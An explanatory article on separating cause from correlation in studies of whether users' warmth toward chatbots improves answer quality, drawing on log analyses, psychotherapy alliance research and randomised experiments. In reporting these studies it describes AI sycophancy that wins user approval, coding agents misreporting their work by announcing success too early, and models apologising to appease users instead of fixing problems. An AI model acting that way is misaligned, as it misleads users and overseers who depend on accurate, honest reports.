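# Separating cause from correlate in studies of user rapport and AI output quality

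## What is the question, and why can a correlation not answer it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a text by training on huge amounts of human writing. Some people say please and thank you, some insult the chatbot, and others just state what they want. People who are friendly to a model often seem to get better answers. Whether the friendliness causes the better answers is a causal question, and several different explanations would produce the same pattern.

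Popular advice conflicts on whether users should be polite to chatbots. Microsoft tells users of its Copilot chatbot to start with "please" and to say thank you, because courtesy "improves the AI's responsiveness and performance". Lee's *Be nice to your chatbot* reports a similar view from the journalist Casey Newton. But Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a panel in Miami that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", as Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much* reported. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes a Penn State test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o got slightly more questions right when the prompts were rude, though researchers at Wharton found no meaningful overall gain from threats.

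Advice to be kind to an AI and advice to be rude to it both claim that changing the tone of a request, while keeping the request itself the same, will improve the answer. Someone who looks back over a month of chats may notice that the friendly ones went well. That doesn't show that friendliness improved the answers, because the good answers may have come first and made the user friendlier.

### How a user's warmth could reach the reply

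A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model processes all the text so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The context holds the operator's standing instructions, the earlier messages and replies, and the user's newest message. Some products also keep notes about a user between conversations and paste them into the context, which is what "stored memory" means here. Training sets the model's parameters, and ordinary chatting does not change them.

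If one user is fond of the model and another despises it, but both send the same context, the replies they get come from the same probability distribution. A user's warmth can affect the replies only through the text or through stored memory.

A friendly user may type "thank you", but may also explain the problem more fully or correct a mistake more patiently, and all of that is text too. Scott Valdez, a company founder quoted in TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT*, thinks polite users get better answers only because polite phrasing tends to come with richer prompts. The extra detail is an effect of politeness if deciding to be polite makes a person write more fully. But if careful writers are both polite and detailed by habit, politeness may have no effect on the answers.

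Microsoft's own explanation is that models learn from human conversations, so a polite reply is the likely continuation of a polite message. This is plausible as a claim about tone, but it explains better performance only if courtesy also goes along with better help in human writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests something similar, that models reproduce a human association between rudeness and failed cooperation, but contrasts this with the Penn State result.

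### What counts as warmth, and what counts as quality

*Rapport* is a friendly, cooperative relation between a user and a model, as shown in the conversation or reported by the user. *User warmth* is narrower, covering only the friendliness of the user's own messages (thanks, praise, courtesy), and its opposite is hostility. Because rapport depends on both sides of the conversation, a study that scores it from a whole transcript and then correlates it with the quality of the replies includes the replies in both measures.

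One user message and the model's reply to it make up a *turn*. Write $W_t$ for the warmth of the user's message in turn $t$, and $Q_t$ for the *output quality* of the reply, meaning how good it is. Quality has three parts, which need separate scores:

- Helpfulness is how far the reply does what the user needs done.
- Honesty is whether the reply matches what the model has grounds to assert, including how sure it sounds.
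- Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment, so a good reply has little of it.

Suppose a user who has spent a pleasant afternoon working with a model on an investor pitch thanks it warmly and asks it to polish the last slide, which says revenue has tripled from 40,000 to 100,000 dollars. The model returns a well-formatted slide and congratulates the user on tripling revenue. The reply is very helpful on layout and wording, since the slide is nearly ready to use. It is also sycophantic, because it praises a mistake, as 100,000 is only two and a half times 40,000. The reply is dishonest as well if the model had worked out the right ratio before writing "tripled", but merely wrong if it never checked, and the slide doesn't show which happened. An overall score of eight out of ten would hide these differences, and a friendly afternoon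 could plausibly raise helpfulness and sycophancy together.

The friendliness of a reply does not reliably indicate its substance either. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disputes one of their claims. On average, 85% of the replies validated the user and about a third apologised. Yet 58.7% of the apologetic replies kept the original claim, so a grader who treated an apology as a concession would be wrong more often than not. Among unapologetic replies, 68.1% kept the claim.

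### Five ways to get the same correlation

Within a conversation the order of events is fixed. The user writes, the model replies, and the user writes again with that reply on the screen:

$$W_1 \rightarrow Q_1 \rightarrow W_2 \rightarrow Q_2 \rightarrow \dots$$

An arrow from $W_t$ to $Q_t$ stands for the *forward effect*, the effect of the user's warmth on the quality of later replies. The popular advice is about this effect. The effect can also extend beyond $Q_t$ to subsequent replies, because a warm message stays in the context.

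The arrow from $Q_t$ to $W_{t+1}$ is the *reverse effect*, in which people thank a model that has just helped them and are curt with one that has not. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) gives a hint of it in real conversations. The odds of a hostile next message were 1.56 times as high after a reply in which the model apologised, or 1.25 times as high with earlier hostility held fixed.

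The task and the user also belong in the diagram, each with arrows to every $W$ and every $Q$. A third factor that affects both warmth and quality is called a *confounder*. Task difficulty is the obvious example. Almost any model replies well to an easy request, and the user making it tends to be warmer because they haven't spent hours stuck on a bug.

Many confounders come from *selection*, meaning differences that exist before the model replies because people choose different models, tasks or conversation lengths. If people who pay for a stronger model also tend to be more courteous, courtesy will correlate with quality across the user base even if it has no effect on quality. A researcher who keeps only long conversations also changes the mix of tasks. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations and found that they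 averaged 6.5 turns for the lowest-stakes tasks and 12.4 for the highest-stakes tasks.

The last explanation is *shared measurement error*. If users rate both how friendly a conversation felt and how good the answers were, a cheerful user will rate both higher, and the two ratings will correlate even if warmth and quality themselves do not. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment that led some participants to expect a better model than they got, and others a worse one. This framing had no detectable effect on the quality of the work they produced with the model, but the model's actual capability did. Users' evaluations, however, "reflect expectations more than performance", according to the paper's subtitle.

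Deas and McKeown (2025) report a correlation in *Artificial Impressions* that we can check these explanations against. They took the first message from each of 2,000 real conversations and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate how warm the message appeared to each of three small language models. A much larger model then graded the replies from 1 to 9. Replies to warmer messages got better grades in all three models, with message length, reply length and the writer's apparent competence held fixed. The coefficients ran from 0.49 to 1.07 on a log-odds scale, so moving from a surely cold message to a surely warm one multiplies the odds of a higher grade by between 1.6 and 2.9.

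Within a conversation, reply quality cannot affect the warmth of the first message, because no reply comes before it. The other alternative explanations remain possible. The probes were trained to detect warmth using synthetic messages. Among the printed examples, a warm message asks for help with a budget, while a cold one mostly asks what the point of talking to a chatbot is, and it is hard to write an excellent reply to the cold one. The probes also score tweets in African American Language as less warm than tweets in mainstream English, so the warmth score partly tracks who is writing. And if the grading model was given the user's message as well as the reply, the message's tone could have influenced the grade directly. Warmth may well improve replies, but Deas and McKeown claim only that it predicts quality, and the result supports no more than that.

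### What a causal effect is

At a given point in a conversation, a user could make the same request in a warm message or a plain one. Let $Q_t(1)$ be the quality of the reply to the warm message and $Q_t(0)$ the quality of the reply to the plain one. The causal effect of warmth at that point is $Q_t(1) - Q_t(0)$. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same message can get different replies, so the effect should be averaged over many draws. A study must also specify which conversations it averages over, which two versions of the message it compares and which part of quality it scores. These choices define its *estimand*, the exact causal quantity it sets out to estimate. For example, comparing thanks with no thanks gives a different estimand from comparing an insult with a neutral request.

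In ordinary use only one of the two replies ever exists. Observers therefore compare warm messages from some conversations with plain messages from others, and the difference they find splits into two pieces (writing $W = 1$ for a message that really was warm, and dropping the $t$):

$$E[Q(1) \mid W{=}1] - E[Q(0) \mid W{=}0] = E[Q(1) - Q(0) \mid W{=}1] + \{E[Q(0) \mid W{=}1] - E[Q(0) \mid W{=}0]\}$$

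The first term on the right is the effect of warmth in the conversations where users were warm. The term in curly braces is the gap that would remain if every user had written plainly. Reverse causation, confounders and selection all contribute to that gap, and a biased grader adds a separate error.

A made-up example shows how large a gap can appear even when warmth has no effect. Replies to easy tasks score 9 and replies to hard tasks score 5, whatever the tone. If 80% of warm messages but only 40% of plain ones concern easy tasks, the warm messages average 8.2 and the plain ones 6.6. The 1.6-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Collecting a million more conversations would make the estimate more precise, but the difference would still not be an effect of warmth.

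The solution is for someone other than the user to choose the tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) does this by varying the politeness of prompts to five models in three languages and measuring the effect on output. It contrasts this approach with earlier studies that looked only at how users behave.

### The same puzzle in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have been arguing for decades about a very similar correlation. Their counterpart to rapport is the *alliance*. In the psychologist Edward Bordin's influential version, it consists of the patient and therapist's agreement on the goals of therapy, their agreement on its tasks, and the bond between them. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

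Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples, with about 30,000 patients, and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Squaring the correlation shows that alliance is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation is modest but consistent. Only 2% of the samples had a negative correlation, and the figure for therapy over the internet, by phone or by video was almost the same, at 0.275.

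Patients often start to improve early. A patient's depression score might fall by ten points in the first four sessions and by another five over the rest of the treatment. If she fills in the alliance questionnaire after session four, she may give her therapist high marks because she already feels much better. In a study that correlates alliance with total improvement, her score would seem to predict all fifteen points, though ten of them came before it was measured. Klein (2003) made this objection and added that early improvement may both strengthen the bond and predict further improvement, which would make it a confounder even for later change. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* (2021) describes an early study by DeRubeis and Feeley in which early alliance did not predict later change in symptoms, but improvement did predict later alliance.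 In *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) also raised the possibility of a selection effect, in which people who form good alliances would have done well without therapy.

Flückiger and colleagues tested this objection. In 66 studies that reported both figures, the average correlation was 0.25 before adjustment for factors such as the patient's condition at intake and early change, and 0.22 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against the view that alliance is only a by-product of getting better, but doesn't rule it out, because each team could adjust only for the factors it had measured. The correlation was also higher when researchers measured alliance late in treatment (0.30) than early (0.22). That would happen if improvement strengthened the alliance, although measurements taken close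 together in time tend to correlate more anyway.

Flückiger and colleagues argue that no experiment can settle the causal question directly, because randomly assigning patients to a good or bad alliance is neither ethical nor conceptually possible. With a chat model, a researcher can at least assign the wording, by sending the same conversation twice and changing only the tone of the last message.

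## Does a user's warmth follow from what the model just did?

In everyday use, users choose their own tone after reading the model's last reply. The quality of that reply can therefore affect their tone, which could create a strong correlation by itself. Suppose a model gives good replies throughout half of its conversations and bad replies throughout the other half, whatever tone the user takes. After each of the first three replies, the user has a 30% chance of saying thanks if the replies are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Then 71% of the conversations that contain a thank-you are good ones, against 32% of the conversations without one. Politeness would appear to improve the replies even though it had no effect on them.

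### Hostility after an apology

The largest body of evidence on the reverse effect concerns hostility, which is easier to find in a log than warmth. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from 2023. Most of the users in the dataset were trying out models on a demonstration site or on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing them.

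Zeng and colleagues looked for hostility in two ways. They searched for word patterns covering insults, threats, profanity, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and a few other categories, and they used the dataset's existing harassment and hate labels, which came from OpenAI's moderation filter. They then took 721,020 pairs of a model's reply and the user's next message, and compared the 59,300 in which the model had apologised with the rest.

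| | Word patterns | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile next message after an apology | 3.16% | 1.73% |
| Hostile next message after other replies | 1.66% | 0.64% |
| Odds ratio with controls | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| Odds ratio with earlier hostility also held fixed | 1.25 | 1.64 |

In absolute terms the difference is small. By the word patterns, a thousand apologies come with about fifteen extra hostile messages.

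The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the word patterns, the odds of hostility are 0.0326 after an apology and 0.0169 after other replies, so the raw odds ratio is about 1.9. Refusals explain part of this difference, since models often say sorry when they decline a request, and refusals also precede hostility. Controlling for refusals, hedging, reply length and position in the conversation lowers the ratio to 1.56.

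The last row adjusts for users who were already angry. The odds of a hostile message were 26.6 times as high if the user's previous message was also hostile, and a model is more likely to apologise to someone who has just complained. Holding the previous message's hostility fixed lowers the odds ratio for apologies to 1.25, which removes about half of the association on the log-odds scale.

The half that disappears may still include some reverse effect, because the earlier hostility may itself have been a reaction to a bad reply. The half that remains may not all be causal, because the control records only whether the detector flagged the previous message. The detector would not flag a message like "no, that's still wrong," but such a message makes both an apology and an angry follow-up more likely.

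An apology is also only a rough sign that something went wrong. Nobody scored the quality of the replies, and in a sample of genuine apologies, 56.6% came with a refusal or no real answer, while the rest came with a substantive answer. The figure of 1.25 therefore doesn't measure the effect of a bad reply or of the word "sorry". Zeng and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to apologise to appease users instead of fixing the problem, which annoys people further, but they add that only an experiment could establish this.

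The association is fairly robust. It appears in 20 of the 23 models with enough data, and it holds after excluding refusals (1.62) or conversations with any jailbreak attempt (1.52).

A bigger worry is that the detectors flag many messages that don't mistreat the assistant. When an AI judge checked a sample of the messages that matched the word patterns, it confirmed 82% of the jailbreaks but only 30% of the insults and 11.5% of the profanity. Much of the rest was fiction, pasted text or code. Of the messages that only the moderation filter flagged, 8.1% were aimed at the model. At least one of the two detectors flagged 3% of user messages, but Zeng and colleagues estimate that only about 0.9% mistreat the assistant.

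Random errors of this kind would pull the odds ratio towards 1, so the true association could be stronger. As a check, they reran the analysis with only the more reliable categories, and the ratio rose from 1.56 to 1.69. But jailbreaks and sexual requests make up most of those categories. Someone who asks for an explicit story, gets an apology and asks again more forcefully counts as hostile, though they may be persistent without being angry. These detectors mostly can't distinguish persistence from anger, which matters for a study of warmth.

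### Hostility before the first reply

A user's first message comes before the model has done anything in the conversation, so Zeng and colleagues used first messages to separate the hostility that users bring with them from the hostility that develops later. The share of first messages that the moderation filter flagged as hostile varied 36-fold across models, from 0.20% to 7.03%. The share of later messages varied less than sevenfold, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Many first messages were copies of the same prompt, but removing the duplicates still left a 15-fold range.

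So the differences between models come mostly from selection. Users harassed the small open model fastchat-t5-3b in 7.21% of its conversations and Anthropic's claude-1 in 0.54%. Much of this thirteenfold gap was already present in users' first messages, before either model had replied. First messages don't isolate selection perfectly, because a hostile one could be a reaction to an earlier conversation, and the dataset has no user identifiers with which to check.

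Hostility also changes over a conversation. Jailbreak attempts and aggressive demands are most common in the first message, as one would expect if people arrive with a prepared prompt. Insults, threats and swearing become more common later, rising from 0.53% of messages in the second turn to 1.25% in the twelfth among conversations that lasted at least twelve turns. Because these are the same conversations throughout, the rise can't come from calm users leaving early. It fits growing frustration, but most of these matches are profanity, and the judge rejected most matches in that category. Stories that get cruder would produce a similar rise.

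### Why apologetic models get less abuse

Across 24 models, the relationship reverses. The models that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of -0.47 (95% confidence interval -0.74 to -0.08).

Both results can be true. For example, model A might apologise in 10% of its replies, with 2% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies getting a hostile answer. Model B might apologise in only 2% of its replies, with 6% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies getting a hostile answer. For both models, hostile answers are twice as common after an apology. But overall, users are hostile after 1.1% of A's replies and 3.1% of B's, so the model that apologises more gets fewer hostile answers. Inferring what happens within conversations from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and here it would get the direction of the relationship wrong.

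Zeng and colleagues think that models with more safety and politeness training apologise more, attract calmer users and frustrate people less. If apologetic models attracted calmer users, those users should send fewer hostile first messages, but the correlation between apology rate and first-message hostility was only 0.05. The data therefore fit better with the explanation that these models frustrate people less, though with 24 models neither explanation is secure.

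The comparison inside conversations uses a regression without fixed effects, so it does not compare each conversation only with itself. Some of the remaining association could therefore arise because certain conversations contain more apologies and more hostility throughout, for example because the model can't do the task or the user is irritable. The setting is also unusual, since many people used Chatbot Arena in 2023 to provoke the models, which were far weaker than today's. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim. Their data make a reverse effect likely, but 1.25 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

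### Thanks, complaints and silence

Logs from people at work also include some warmth. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. An AI classifier rated the tone of every user message except the first in each conversation. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% were positive. One developer wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error", and another wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!".

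The seven-to-one imbalance probably overstates how often the assistant failed relative to how often it succeeded. As Nam and colleagues point out, a user who needs a better answer has to write again, while a satisfied user often doesn't. Much of the warmth that good replies produce never gets typed, so a study of messages will tend to miss it.

Nam and colleagues treated tone as a reaction to the previous reply from the start, so their counts can't show how often it was one. They also compared tone with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the two were clearly associated in the 32 cases where a developer had used a button and the tone was not neutral. That is a small sample, and a developer in a bad mood might both press thumbs-down and write curtly. Nam and colleagues also warn that people may be pleased with an answer that is subtly wrong.

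Other researchers build the same assumption into their scores. For *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), reviewers checked an AI judge's satisfaction ratings partly by reading the user's next message, and they counted gratitude as satisfaction with the previous reply. This is a sensible way to measure satisfaction, but if a study of rapport used such a score to measure quality, warmth and quality would correlate by definition.

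Thanks often appear at the end of a successful exchange, according to the coding guide in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026). But they were rare in the study's 10,536 ChatGPT messages, which came from the accounts of 36 undergraduates. A search for "thank you" or "thanks" matched 31 times, compared with 154 for "please".

The same students often became more polite after an error. When ChatGPT kept getting a logic quiz wrong and apologising, one student patiently presented the question again and told it "there is no issue tho". Ammari and colleagues read this as an attempt to coax the system back into working. Other students left without complaint. One asked for recent fiction and got a synopsis of a novel that doesn't exist. The student asked where to find the book, then asked one unrelated question and stopped. A bad reply can therefore be followed by hostility,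 extra courtesy or no reaction, so an analysis based on the assumption that quality always raises warmth will predict the wrong direction in some of these cases.

Users can also say thanks simply to end a conversation. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) includes a conversation in which the model misidentifies a television episode, apologises twice and takes too long to answer. The user changes the subject, then leaves with "Thanks for talking to me."

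The text of a conversation gives a weak signal of what the user thought. Gooding and Grefenstette gave a language model the full transcripts of about 2,100 conversations that users had rated, and tested whether it could tell which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. It was right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' messages alone. Their best result in English was about 33%, on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% (the share of labels that indicated dissatisfaction) and perfect detection scores 100%.

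Complaints are much more common when people work with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions, the figure was 50.2%.

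Pushback can be polite, since "please use the existing function instead" would count as a correction. It also doesn't mean that the session failed, as an AI judge gave 87.5% of all the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users of coding agents clearly react to what the agent has just done, but the pushback rate is weak evidence of whether they become less friendly.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what triggers these reactions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used an AI pipeline to find 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. In 38% of the breakdowns the agent had violated an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. A breakdown could fall into more than one of these categories.

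Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer's correction or pushback made it visible, so their data leave out failures that developers quietly fixed themselves. The data can show which failures led to complaints, but not how often a failure leads to one, and that rate is needed to estimate the reverse effect.

In their results, only 9.33% of the breakdowns had a resolution visible in the log, and 91.49% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. An irritated message often contains the information the agent needs, so if the next reply is better, the correction is a more likely cause than the irritation.

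### When flattery earns the approval

In all of these logs, a researcher has to infer from the order of events that the reply changed the user's attitude. Experiments on sycophancy avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign the model's behavior and then ask people what they thought of it. The results suggest that a model can win approval without being more useful or accurate.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people each read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined being the writer and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the second, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had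 hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

In both experiments people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same overall conclusion.

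In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the replies that contradicted the commenters' verdict, so by that standard they rated the worse advice higher. The live experiment has no such standard, because its conflicts were deliberately ambiguous. Its comparison model was also instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may be due to people's dislike of being condemned.

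Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the missing comparison, a model with no special instructions. They tested GPT-5.4-mini as this baseline and with three personas: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, and a strongly sycophantic one. In automated tests, all four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

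Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned persona. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly from the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the personas to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails was almost the same in all four groups. Scores for emails in the objective group differed from those in the baseline group by 0.03 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval -0.13 to 0.18).

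Naveed and Fain did not separate the content of the model's replies from their tone. An assistant told to point out problems in people's reasoning may also sound colder, and users may have been reacting to that. The accuracy scores and the users' ratings also come from different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. Still, users gave the lowest ratings to the persona that was best at holding on to correct answers.

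Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that more flattery can also make people like a chatbot slightly less. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Before some decisions, they talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. In the baseline version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, and the researchers carried out that choice for a small share of participants.

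These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They also conflict with the other experiments less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flatterer with a critic. Naveed and Fain found that making a model more critical than the baseline lowered approval, while making it more flattering didn't raise it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only the move towards more flattery and found a slight drop. All of this fits the idea that ordinary models are already about as agreeable as people want, and that approval drops when a model becomes more critical. The tasks may matter too, since someone choosing an investment has more use for a counterargument than someone who wants to hear that a quarrel wasn't their fault.

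If users become warmer when the model agrees with them, a friendly conversation could indicate that the model has been agreeing too much. Warmth would then correlate with sycophancy even if friendly messages had no effect on the model. An honest correction could also make a user less friendly, so in a log, less friendly users would appear to get more accurate answers.

The step from approval to warmth has the least support. These experiments rely mainly on questionnaires, which don't measure whether people who approved of the model also wrote to it more kindly. This could be tested directly with the eight-round chats that Cheng and colleagues ran. They assigned the flattering model at random, so any difference in how warmly the two groups wrote after the first reply would be an effect of the model's behaviour.

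## What else could make warmth and quality rise together?

Warmth and quality could rise together even if users never reacted to a model's replies. A third factor, such as an easy task, may raise both. The score for one may also partly reflect the other, as when a grader reads the user's thanks before judging the reply.

### Easy tasks and friendly users

In a hypothetical set of 200 requests to the same model, half are easy and half are hard. Users are warm in 70 of the 100 easy conversations but only 30 of the hard ones. The model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, whatever the user's tone.

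| | Warm users succeed | Cool users succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 15 of 30 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| All tasks | 78 of 100 (78%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

Tone makes no difference to either kind of task, yet over all tasks warm users do 16 points better. The whole gap comes from the easier tasks they bring. Write $s_E$ and $s_H$ for the success rates on easy and hard tasks, and $p_W$ and $p_C$ for the share of warm and cool users whose task is easy. Then

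$$\text{gap} = (s_E - s_H)(p_W - p_C) = (0.9 - 0.5)(0.7 - 0.3) = 0.16$$

The formula also helps rule out many suspected confounders as the sole explanation for a 16-point gap. Neither bracket can exceed 1, so a two-way split like this one can explain the gap by itself only if it changes success by at least 16 points and is at least 16 points more common among warm users.

Comparing warm and cool users only on tasks of the same difficulty removes the bias completely here, because the difficulty of every task is known. Suppose instead that a classifier labels difficulty correctly 80% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. Among the tasks it labels easy, warm users succeed 86% of the time and cool users 75%. Among those it labels hard, the figures are 65% and 54%. A gap of almost 11 points remains in both groups, so labels with this accuracy remove only about a third of the bias.

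Task difficulty is hard to label accurately. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, in 9,374 runs. Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved looked easy by the usual standards. Each needed at most ten changes to a single file, and human annotators had estimated that a fix would take no more than an hour. Even the best agents usually patched a symptom instead of the cause. A researcher who trusted the annotators would have labeled these tasks easy and attributed the failures to something other than difficulty, possibly how polite the user was.

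Mehtiyev and Assunção also found a correlation that reversed when they controlled for difficulty. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

The comparison within tasks is also confounded, because the successful and failed runs come from different agents, and a more capable agent may both work longer and succeed more often. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same agent took more steps on the same task. Researchers studying warmth face the same choice. They can compare one user's friendly and unfriendly conversations, which lets the tasks differ, or compare several users on one task, which lets the people differ.

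### Skilled users and stronger models

How well a conversation goes depends partly on how well the user explains the request. About half of the 250,000 Claude.ai conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed contained some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. An AI classifier attributed 19.4% of these cases to the user and 38.6% to the model. In the other 42.0%, problems on both sides compounded each other, typically because the user left something out and the model then guessed wrong. So if polite users also write their requests more carefully, politeness will correlate with smoother conversations.

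This bias could also make warmth look less helpful than it is, because experts may well be terse. Its direction can even depend on how a study measures quality. In *Mind the Style* (2026), participants had to locate an embassy with a chatbot's guidance. Those who used chatbots more often were more satisfied but less likely to get the location right. If frequent users are also friendlier, which the experiment didn't test, warmth would correlate positively with satisfaction and negatively with success in the same conversations.

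The choice of model can matter more than either. Six of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents ran different language models inside the same software, SWE-agent. The weakest model solved 15.1% of the tasks and the strongest 66.6%, a difference of 51.5 points. If equal numbers of people used those two models, and 60% of the stronger model's users were warm compared with 40% of the weaker one's, then by the formula above warm users would do about 10 points better than the others, even if their tone had no effect.

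Those six models span more than a year of progress, so the gap between models that people use in the same month will often be smaller. Still, users of different models can differ before they get any reply, as their opening messages did in the LMSYS data. The model is an easy confounder to remove, because logs normally record which model wrote each reply, and a researcher can compare warm and cool messages sent to the same version.

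### Time and exposure

Warmth and quality can also rise together because both change with time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

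With each session, people felt 0.15 points closer to the chatbot on average, and rated it 0.14 points more competent and 0.14 points more useful. These increases did not differ between the three groups, so personalisation doesn't explain them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure. But every group chatted daily, so the trial can't separate exposure from other changes over the five days, such as practice at answering the same questions.

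Across all 4,960 conversations, closeness and usefulness would rise together partly because both were higher on day five than on day one. That would happen even if feeling close to a chatbot did nothing to make it more useful. Comparing people on the same day removes this part of the correlation. Similarly, people disclosed more about themselves as they grew closer to the chatbot, and Akbulut and colleagues decline to say that either caused the other.

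A new version of the model can produce the same pattern in a log that covers many months. If the replies improve in the spring and users happen to become friendlier over the same period, warmth will correlate with quality.

The amount people use a chatbot is harder to account for, because they choose it themselves. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to text or voice chatbots and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot longer each day had worse outcomes, such as spending less time with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people who were already struggling may have chatted more. Adjusting for each person's answers at the start of the trial helps, but it can't account for needs the questionnaires missed or for a bad week during the trial.

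Other evidence makes this kind of selection plausible. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to make them lonelier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that people's earlier beliefs and needs affect both what they ask an assistant and how they respond to it.

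A randomised trial can include comparisons that nobody randomised. If researchers randomly assign the chatbot's personality and then report that warmer users got better answers, that finding is still only a correlation, because they didn't randomly assign the users' warmth. Random assignment supports causal claims only about differences between the assigned groups.

### How saying thanks changes the rating

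The remaining explanations concern measurement. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experiment on whether thanking a chatbot changes what people think of the reply they just received. The researcher built a chat program that suggested users respond with thanks in one condition, suggested a simple acknowledgment of the reply in another, and made no suggestion in the third.

When people used the grateful suggestions, they reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They also became more willing to use chatbots often. Because the thanks came after the reply, they changed the user's opinion of it without improving it. Perhaps people infer from their own thanks that they had something to be thankful for.

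Users could decide whether to send the suggested message, and those who were already pleased were probably more likely to send it. Comparing people who sent thanks with people who didn't would therefore confuse the effect of thanking with the effect of already being pleased. Comparing everyone in the gratitude condition with everyone in the other two avoids this problem.

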